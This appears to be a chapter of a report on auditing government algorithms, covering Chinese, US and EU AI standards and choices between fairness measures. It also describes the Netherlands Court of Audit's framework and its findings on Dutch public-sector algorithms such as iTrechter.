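The main difficulty for a government audit is that an ethics bot follows the user's values. The user of the benefits system is the official, but the claimant bears the consequences. A bot trained on officials' past decisions would reproduce the office's habits, including any habit of trusting the software too much. The Etzionis designed ethics bots mainly for devices that individuals own. They accept that some kind of polling may be unavoidable for systems that a community uses, such as cameras that scan public places for uncivil behaviour. This brings back the problem of finding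 out what the community values. An auditor can use mainly the first half of their argument, that the law should decide the values nobody may opt out of.

### Chinese, American and European standards

Governments have also written their own standards, which differ on what an AI system should be tested for. The table compares three of them.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
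| Covers | Generative AI services for the public | Large language models that federal agencies buy | High-risk systems, for example in hiring or education |
| Main demand | Avoid 31 listed risks | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Pass mark | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all listed risks | None | None in the AI Act |
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since 1 November 2025 | In effect; due to lapse in December 2027 | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

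China's standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is the closest to an exam. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, breaches of privacy and, in services such as medical information, unhelpful answers. An assessment needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which the assessor updates at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

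The standard's reference methods also test whether a model refuses too many or too few questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. Questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs also belong in the second sample, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China.

These numbers make the test easy to repeat, but they can hide a serious fault. In a bank of 2,000 questions, as few as 50 need to concern age discrimination, and a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. An auditor who cared about age discrimination would want a separate pass mark for it.

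The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions notes that such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators cite them. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. CSET also said, in its notes on a 2024 forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

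The US government sets requirements for AI through its own purchases. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to include two principles in new contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

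Under the memo, agencies must request four things from a vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency may ask for more, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, or results from tests that ask it matching questions about opposing political positions. The memo doesn't define a score that counts as neutral, and a score would not be enough to show whether a model complies, because the rule forbids intentional slant. An auditor can use matching questions to show that a model treats two parties differently, but the developer's instructions and training records are better evidence of whether the difference was intended, though a reseller may not have those records.

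Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the principles to its procurement in a letter that May. The contract should allow the agency to end the contract if a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem. The memo is dated 11 December 2025 and expires two years later unless the budget office decides otherwise.

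The EU starts from legal rights. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. A single overall pass mark fits this approach poorly, because an applicant whom a hiring tool unlawfully rejects for her ethnicity has a valid complaint even if the tool treated 95% of applicants properly.

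The three governments also use the same words for different things. In Vought's memo, "bias" mainly means ideological bias. The Chinese list has nine kinds of discrimination, including by occupation, region and health. Both governments want accurate answers, but China's standard measures accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception", whereas the American one stresses evidence and uncertainty. An accurate account of a Chinese government failure might meet the American requirement and still count in China as harming the national image. An auditor could therefore make little use of an international certificate of "trustworthy AI" unless it named the standard behind it.

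### The EU's unfinished technical standards

The EU intended technical standards to supply much of the detail that the AI Act leaves out. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Companies do not have to use them, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

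Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. Five years later it had finished one standard in direct support of the Act, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard covers how providers set up a quality management system, the internal procedures an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is not specific to any sector, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for the error rate a benefits system is allowed.

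More of that detail could come from standards that the committee has yet to finish. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity as still under development. DIN, the German standards body, opened the human oversight draft to public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The draft's table of contents, published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), lists clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers, overriding and reversing outputs, and testing for automation bias, which are the right subjects for filling in the benefits-office table.

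The committee's draft on risk management goes further into questions of value. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft describes how to judge whether a provider's precautions achieve "an acceptable level of risk", including risk to fundamental rights. Engineers have long decided what risk is acceptable for the guard on a machine, but it is less obvious that a standards committee should decide what risk of discrimination is acceptable. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about the committee's transparency and its range of experts.

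In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to develop standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, and that the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a trade union objected that a test of human oversight was too weak, the test might therefore be in use before anyone answered the objection. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

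The EU also postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms. The law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

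Until the new dates arrive, a market surveillance authority cannot penalise the maker of a hiring tool for poor human oversight under Article 14. An audit office can still use the article as a criterion, preferably with the agency's agreement, which Canada's auditors obtained for their own criteria. It should then describe a shortfall as poor practice, not as a breach of the Act. Data protection and equality law already apply and may support a stronger finding.

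### Auditing without agreement on values

Auditors cannot wait for everyone to agree on values. One option is to audit only against existing law. This is appealing for an unelected auditor because a legislature has already chosen the values and a court can correct the auditor's reading of them. The Etzionis' distinction between binding and personal values also supports this approach.

Existing law may not cover every harm that an AI system causes. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent a year examining whether existing law protects people from AI, and it took evidence on systems that profile prisoners and flag workers for discipline without good cause. The committee concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many laws may apply, but that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused" and nobody coordinates the regulators. An auditor who checked only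 for compliance with existing law would have to ignore some of the harms the committee heard about. Where a law does apply, somebody still has to decide what a phrase such as "effectively overseen" requires.

A second approach makes each public body justify its own standard. The benefits office would state what it expects of its officials, why it chose 80%, and what happens to the people the officials fail to clear. This lets standards differ between services, since a hospital may need stricter oversight than a library. But the office might write its reasons after seeing its results. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight an organisation could justify any form of oversight as the "best possible" one. The office should therefore record the threshold and the reasons before it switches the system on, and the auditor should check the date on the document.

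Others propose agreeing on a procedure and leaving the values open. EN 18286 largely does this, and so do the American documentation rules. People who disagree about neutrality can still agree that a vendor should disclose its tests. Measures of fairness can conflict, but people can agree on who chooses the measure and whom they must consult first. Procedure also gives the auditor something definite to check. But procedure alone has the same weakness as a checklist, because an office can hold every required meeting and still approve a system that works badly.

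The approaches work better together. Existing law sets the minimum, a fixed procedure determines who chooses the threshold and when, and the public body defends its choice in writing. The auditor then tests whether the system meets the threshold and explains how that threshold affects people. Even if the benefits office meets its 80% target, the audit report should mention the 18 honest claimants in every 1,000 who lose a payment, so that the legislature can decide whether that is acceptable.

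## Choosing a measure of fairness

If 18 in every 1,000 honest claimants lose a payment, a legislature may ask who they are. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the system may be unfair to that group even though it meets its overall target. To test for this, an auditor has to choose what to compare between groups, and the usual measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

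### Three ideas of fair treatment

Suppose an employer uses a tool to shortlist applicants from two groups of 1,000. The base rate, here the share of applicants suitable for the job, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups the tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Suitable and on the shortlist | 320 | 160 |
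| Unsuitable and on the shortlist | 120 | 160 |
| Total on the shortlist | 440 | 320 |
| Precision | 73% | 50% |

One option is equal selection rates, which researchers call statistical parity. This measure rests on the idea that groups should share opportunities in proportion to their numbers. The tool fails this measure because it shortlists 44% of group A and 32% of group B.

An auditor can instead compare error rates (the false positive rate and recall), on the principle that people who are alike in the way that matters should face the same risk of a mistake. The tool treats both groups identically by this measure, since a suitable applicant from either group has an 80% chance of reaching the shortlist.

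Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires the same share of each group's shortlist to be suitable. The tool fails badly, because 73% of group A's shortlist is suitable and only half of group B's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, warn that a decision-maker who notices such a difference has an incentive to treat the groups differently. An interviewer might start to discount everyone from group B, including the 160 suitable people.

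Selection rates are the easiest to check because the auditor needs only each applicant's group and result. Precision and error rates require follow-up, as with the benefits claims, and an employer rarely finds out how an applicant it rejected would have done.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. For the hiring tool it is 32% divided by 44%, or 0.73. (Group A's precision is also 73%, by coincidence.) Under the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer could reach 0.80 by shortlisting 32 more people from group B, or by rejecting 40 more from group A without shortlisting anyone else from group B.

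The result depends on which outcome counts as favourable. If the same figures described fraud flags, the favourable outcome would be not being flagged, which would apply to 560 people in group A and 680 in group B. The ratio would then be 0.82, which passes. The rule becomes very lenient when flags are rare. A system that flagged 10% of one group and 1% of another would still pass, with a ratio of 0.91, despite flagging the first group ten times as often. For fraud systems, an auditor should therefore compare the flag rates too.

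Small samples can produce low ratios by chance. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70, but a gap of that size would often arise without any bias. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an independent audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, therefore reports significance tests and group sizes alongside ratios. The agency's staff use a vendor's platform to search for candidates and then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

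Overall, outcomes for men and women did not differ significantly. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. The gap between men and women behind the 0.786 figure was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the significance test does not show that the true ratio is below 0.80, so reporting only a "fail" would overstate the finding. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, from a sample of only 285.

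The audit also found that candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the data altogether, though they made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. No ratio could have revealed this gap. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the pool of candidates with official labour statistics, a check that any auditor could easily copy.

### Scores without a yes or no

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score, so an auditor has to choose a cutoff before calculating a ratio. New York City's hiring-tool law uses the median score of the whole sample, and auditors compare the share of each group that scores above it. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this can miss large disparities. In one of their examples, both groups have an average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. But if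 the standard deviations were 5 and 15, an employer that interviewed only people scoring above 65 would interview about 16% of the more spread-out group and 0.1% of the other.

The problem also appeared in real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten scoring models and used a score of 50 as its cut-off. Filippi and colleagues checked each model by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, whether some group fell below 0.80 depended on whether the median or the company's cut-off was used, and in three of those four the ratio was below 0.80 only at the company's cut-off. With one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off. Comparing average scores, as an earlier draft of the city's rules required, detected even less.

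Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit company Holistic AI, propose two replacements. One is the average of the ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio reaches 0.80. The average isn't obviously better than the median, because it comes to 0.83 for candidates of two or more ethnicities and so would not have revealed the same gap. The other measure would have revealed it. They accept that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use that. If recruiters have no cut-off and work down the list until they have enough people, the auditor should look most closely at the top of the ranking.

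### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, a tool usually cannot satisfy every measure, however well its designers build it. The reason is arithmetic. For one group of *N* people, define:

- *p*: the base rate
- TPR: the true positive rate, another name for recall
- FPR: the false positive rate
- PPV: the positive predictive value, another name for precision

The tool shortlists *N* × *p* × TPR suitable people and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR unsuitable ones. Precision fixes the ratio of unsuitable to suitable people on the shortlist at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

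[(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that if a tool has equal precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates and recall cannot both be equal across the groups unless it produces no false positives.

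In the hiring example, giving both groups equal precision would make the tool fairer by that measure but much less fair by the impact ratio. To match group A's precision of 73% while still finding 80% of suitable people, the tool could shortlist only 7.5% (0.25 × 0.375 × 0.8) of group B's unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% of group A's. Group B's shortlist would shrink from 320 to 220, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.50.

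This arithmetic lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that California's prisons and Wisconsin's courts have used. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. At those rates, the identity implies that a score with equal precision and recall for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. COMPAS also rated a larger share of black reoffenders than white ones as high-risk, which widened the gap. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff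 for "high risk", a score above 4 out of 10, was too low, but a large imbalance remained with the cutoff at 7.

None of this proves that COMPAS was fair. The base rates come from criminal records, which may reflect policing as well as crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% really have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score.
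- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack it get the same average score in both groups.

Simple algebra shows why these clash. Within each group, let *p* be the base rate, *y* the average score of people with the property, and *x* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *y*)/*x* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If both balance conditions hold, the left side is the same for both groups. But the right side is 1.5 for a base rate of 40% and 4 for a base rate of 20%.

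A tool can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect, meaning that *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Accepting approximate fairness doesn't help much, because a tool can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem also covers probabilities that a person assigns, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict between the conditions by returning to human judgement.

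### Choosing by the harm of each error

Kleinberg and colleagues chose not to recommend a measure. An auditor who has to pick one can start with how each kind of mistake affects the person being judged. A mistaken fraud flag can stop an honest claimant's payment, so the false positive rate is the natural measure to compare for the benefits office. In hiring, leaving a suitable applicant off the shortlist is the worse mistake for the applicant, which suggests comparing recall.

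Chouldechova calculates the harm under a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties are three years and one year, and the false positive rates are 40% and 20%, those in the group with the higher rate serve an average of 0.4 years (nearly five months) longer.

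A risk score can call for a different measure of fairness when it is used for a different purpose. US federal courts use a risk score, the PCRA, to support efforts to reduce reoffending. A high score may bring help, in which case people wrongly rated as low-risk lose out. Mistakes can also harm the public. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. The estimates vary enough to justify very different cut-offs.

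Precision matters most when officials read the score and decide for themselves, because they will assume that a 7 means the same for everyone. Selection rates are better if the auditor distrusts the records of who was suitable, for example because they are ratings by prejudiced supervisors.

### Choosing by the legal test

An auditor who checks compliance with equality law has less freedom to choose a measure. In US employment law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in a 1971 case against Duke Power. The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded black workers and had no significant relation to doing the job well.

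The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, describes how a disparate-impact claim now proceeds under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

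The impact ratio helps only to prove the disparity. The employer in the example could respond to the ratio of 0.73 by arguing that the tool finds suitable people equally well in both groups. An auditor should therefore also test whether a different tool or cut-off would find as many suitable people with a smaller gap.

The opinion also argues that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race to even out the results. It gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department had to either base promotions on an exam on which white firefighters had done better or discard the results. The opinion would presume that hiring tests are job-related and limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

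Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reject this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has applied the disparate-impact rules for many years without finding a constitutional conflict. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined.

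The EEOC voted 2-1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The commission's agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office had removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines, but a case on its way to the Supreme Court could affect that too, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. For now, an auditor in the United States can report a ratio of 0.73 as a fact about outcomes but should not call it a breach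 of the law. The auditor also should not suggest a lower pass mark for group B if the groups are races or sexes, because Title VII has forbidden separate cut-offs on employment tests since 1991.

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold, so 0.80 is only a benchmark there. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to justify the practice. Finding suitable staff is a legitimate aim, but if a short work test would find them equally well and exclude fewer people from group B, the employer will struggle to show that its tool is necessary. In the United States,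 the worker has to prove that such an alternative exists.

### Reporting several measures

If the law and the harm to individuals point to different measures, an auditor can report more than one. Filippi and colleagues recommend this for hiring tools. The report should include the underlying counts, so that readers who prefer another measure can calculate it.

The drawback is that each side will quote the figure that favours it. The employer in the example would cite the equal error rates, a rejected applicant would cite the impact ratio, and both would be right. The auditor should therefore say, before seeing the results, which measure will decide the conclusion and why. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for auditors to work from standardised criteria that anyone can read.

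An auditor with several measures can also check an agency's figures against each other. If a tool sometimes flags people wrongly, two groups with different base rates can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate. An agency that reports this combination has at least one figure wrong.

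## Auditing the controls around an algorithm

Many public bodies have never measured their error rates, so auditors have none to check. The most common government audit therefore examines the controls around an algorithm. A control is anything an organisation does to reduce a risk, such as limiting who can change the code or comparing results between groups once a year. The auditor reads documents and interviews staff to find out whether the controls exist and work, and may never run the algorithm.

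### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote its own framework for auditing algorithms because it could find no practical tool. In *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues describe how the Court assembled it from existing rules, including EU data protection law and standards for managing IT. They first had to agree on terms, because lawyers, IT specialists and data scientists meant different things by "bias" and even by "algorithm". The Court defined an algorithm broadly, as a set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. The framework therefore covers a simple benefits calculator as well as a neural network.

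The version of the framework in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) lists 63 risks, each with a question. The table gives one question for each of the framework's five perspectives, with examples of evidence that would answer it. IT general controls are the basic protections that any computer system needs, such as passwords and back-ups. A data protection impact assessment examines risks to privacy.

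| Perspective | Questions | Sample question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | Does the organisation monitor the algorithm periodically? | Dated monitoring reports, and a record of what managers did about a missed target |
| Model and data | 24 | Does the organisation make sure that its choices about the model do not create bias? | A comparison of results between groups, with the underlying counts |
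| Privacy | 15 | Has the organisation done a data protection impact assessment, if one applies? | The assessment, dated before first use, and proof that the organisation took the measures in it |
| IT general controls | 16 | Does the organisation change access rights as soon as an employee leaves or changes jobs? | A list of recent leavers, checked against the list of active accounts |
| Ethics | None of its own | If decisions are automated, do they comply with the law on automated decisions? (from "model and data") | The procedure for getting a person to review a decision, and files from cases where someone did |

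The Court attached ethics to the other four perspectives so that auditors would not discuss it only in the abstract. It uses four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency. Its questions cover data protection more thoroughly than fairness. Most of the IT questions and all the privacy ones come under preventing harm, because they are about protecting data. The Court links one question to human autonomy and four to fairness, although a privacy question also covers discrimination.

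Auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then judge how much risk remains. If a control is ineffective, the remaining risk is high unless the context or some other measure reduces it. An algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on even one of the main elements, which include monitoring, bias, access rights and back-ups. At least two auditors make the first assessment, and the organisation can then respond with more documents. For example, the Court wrote in its draft report on the nine algorithms described below that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, and the office then produced one.

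The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework divides the subject into four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Performance has its own heading, whereas the Dutch framework covers it in a few questions under "model and data". The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. It covers only systems that learn from data, and gives more attention to technical work such as reproducing a model's results. The Dutch framework requires less technical skill and suits a wider range of systems, but auditors can complete it without finding out how often an algorithm is wrong.

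### The 2021 pilot

For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), ministries submitted algorithms that predicted something or recommended an action and had a substantial effect on government decisions. Of these, 29 made decisions automatically and 57 did not. The Court tested its framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommended extra checks on some applications, a system that helped inspectors find objects that did not meet legal standards, and a face recognition system that controlled entry to a building.

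The Court reported that it could examine and assess every algorithm it had identified, even though people often call algorithms black boxes, meaning that nobody outside can see how they work. That is encouraging, but most of the algorithms were fairly simple, none was fully self-learning, and the Court had access that the public lacks.

Even so, the auditors could not check everything. Two of the three owners could not show that their IT controls were adequate, partly because they had left management of the algorithm to someone else and assumed the controls were in place. In another case, the owner had complied with privacy law by not storing certain data, so the auditors could not check whether the algorithm had treated people fairly.

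The pilot also showed why auditors should not apply the questions mechanically. One agency had designed its algorithm to indicate that an application had a problem but not what the problem was, so that staff would investigate for themselves instead of copying the algorithm's answer. An auditor who marked this down as poor explainability might have weakened human oversight.

### Nine algorithms in 2022

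The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms. It looked for algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed most likely to have problems, across a mix of policy areas and technologies. Because the Court picked risky cases, the six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
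|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Assesses whether people are medically fit to drive | Met | – |
| Judicial collection agency (CJIB) | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Met | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be unlawful | Met | – |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Not met | IT controls |
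| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Not met | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Not met | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Not met | No bias checks, no impact assessment, IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Not met | Outsourcing, IT controls |
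| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Not met | Outsourcing, no impact assessment, IT controls |

All three algorithms that passed are technically simple. The collection agency, for example, had a written agreement with the vehicle authority about the quality of the service supplying its data, and it regularly monitored performance and disruptions.

All six organisations that failed had weak IT controls. They did not know whether people who did not need access could see the data or change the algorithm. This is dangerous in a system that awards pensions, but it is not specific to algorithms. The Court had been reporting similar weaknesses in government IT for years.

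The identity office had outsourced the development and management of its passport photo checker under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. As a result, the office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. The Court called the software a black box, although its task is fairly simple. According to the government, it checks such things as whether the head is centred and the eyes are level, partly by using contrast between pixels, and an official makes the final decision. Software that relies on contrast might work less well for some skin tones, but the office could not check whether this was true of its own.

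Most of the organisations had not checked for bias. The Netherlands Court of Audit could not rule out that some of the nine algorithms discriminated, but it did not find that any did. Some organisations also assumed that an algorithm was working properly if it produced no error messages, although a system can drop people's records without producing one. The enterprise agency used its experience to improve its algorithm but had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted. The Court concluded that nobody knew whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications.

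The results also cast doubt on the Court's 2021 finding from the pilot that only simple administrative algorithms with no effect on citizens made decisions automatically. A year later, four of the nine algorithms automatically made some decisions that directly affected people or businesses, including decisions on housing benefit and pensions. The ministries had chosen which algorithms to submit in 2021, which may explain part of the difference.

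### What the government did next

The state secretary for digitalisation, a junior minister, asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the audit. The officers judged that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being, so the algorithms stayed in use while the organisations worked on the faults. If they had been switched off, staff would have had to check more applications by hand. But the government was relying on its own officers to decide how urgent an outside auditor's findings were.

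The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying. In the government's answers to the lower house that October (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022), the justice minister pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective. She argued that in most of the other cases the police had taken a measure but had not documented it well enough. This is a fair point about the published report, which did not give the full results for each algorithm, but an auditor cannot distinguish an undocumented test from one that never happened.

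The minister's legal objection was stronger. She argued in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022) that the Court had tested the police against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, although a separate Dutch law governs police data. Both laws require an impact assessment under certain conditions, and the police had concluded that their system did not meet those conditions. If the police were right, the Court had faulted them for omitting an assessment that the law did not require.

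The two sides also disagreed about bias. The Court warned that if the police had patrolled some neighbourhoods more intensively, the historical data could distort the forecasts. The government replied that the data came mainly from crimes that citizens had reported, so police behaviour had less influence on it. That is plausible for burglary but less convincing for drug dealing, which the system also forecasts and which the police often discover themselves. Comparing the forecasts with later recorded crime in different kinds of neighbourhood would have been more informative than either argument, although patrol patterns could distort those records too.

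The state secretary responsible for migration questioned how a simple search function could be biased, but promised an impact analysis. The search may, for example, work less reliably for some nationalities because names from other alphabets can have several spellings.

The government also began combining the guidelines on algorithms into a single framework, but progress was limited. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported that the government did not know whether many of its AI systems worked as intended.

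### The police's iTrechter

In May 2026 the Court published an examination of iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to search data from cameras and other sensors for signs of crime. On motorways, cameras read the number plate of every passing vehicle, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. If a vehicle matches a profile, the police get a "hit" and decide whether to follow it up. Officers must observe further suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

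The Court assessed one motorway team's use of iTrechter against 48 risks from its framework. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), the police controlled most of these risks well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile before use, and no profile can run for more than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so it can correct mistakes quickly.

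But the police had not done the impact assessment that the law requires for such large-scale processing of personal data. For some profiles, they had not adequately explained why they needed the data. The approval procedure also did not cover the risk of indirect discrimination, which can arise if innocent people in a particular group often behave in the way a profile describes. The software was so outdated that it might fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning for five years to replace it.

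The police also did not track what the hits led to, so they could not determine how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. This meant they could not calculate iTrechter's precision, the share of hits that were correct. The police consider tools like iTrechter very valuable, and they may be right, but they have no figures to support this. They also do not know how many innocent drivers they have stopped because of iTrechter.

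### Audits of national readiness

Some audits look at a whole government's preparations for AI. Twelve national audit offices, coordinated by Israel's, produced the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) of EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the offices used a shared list of more than 92 questions on nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulation, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, staff and language technology. They studied national readiness and did not test individual AI systems.

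The report concludes that ethics "often remains a principles-level commitment without consistent, testable assurance". Six of the eight countries that answered had guidelines or rules on problems such as bias and privacy violations. Only two of nine required developers to audit a system for bias before the public sector used it. Every country that answered had a body responsible for AI regulation, but only five of ten had published guidelines. When governments measured the results of AI, they tended to focus more on whether it had made them more efficient than on how well the models performed.

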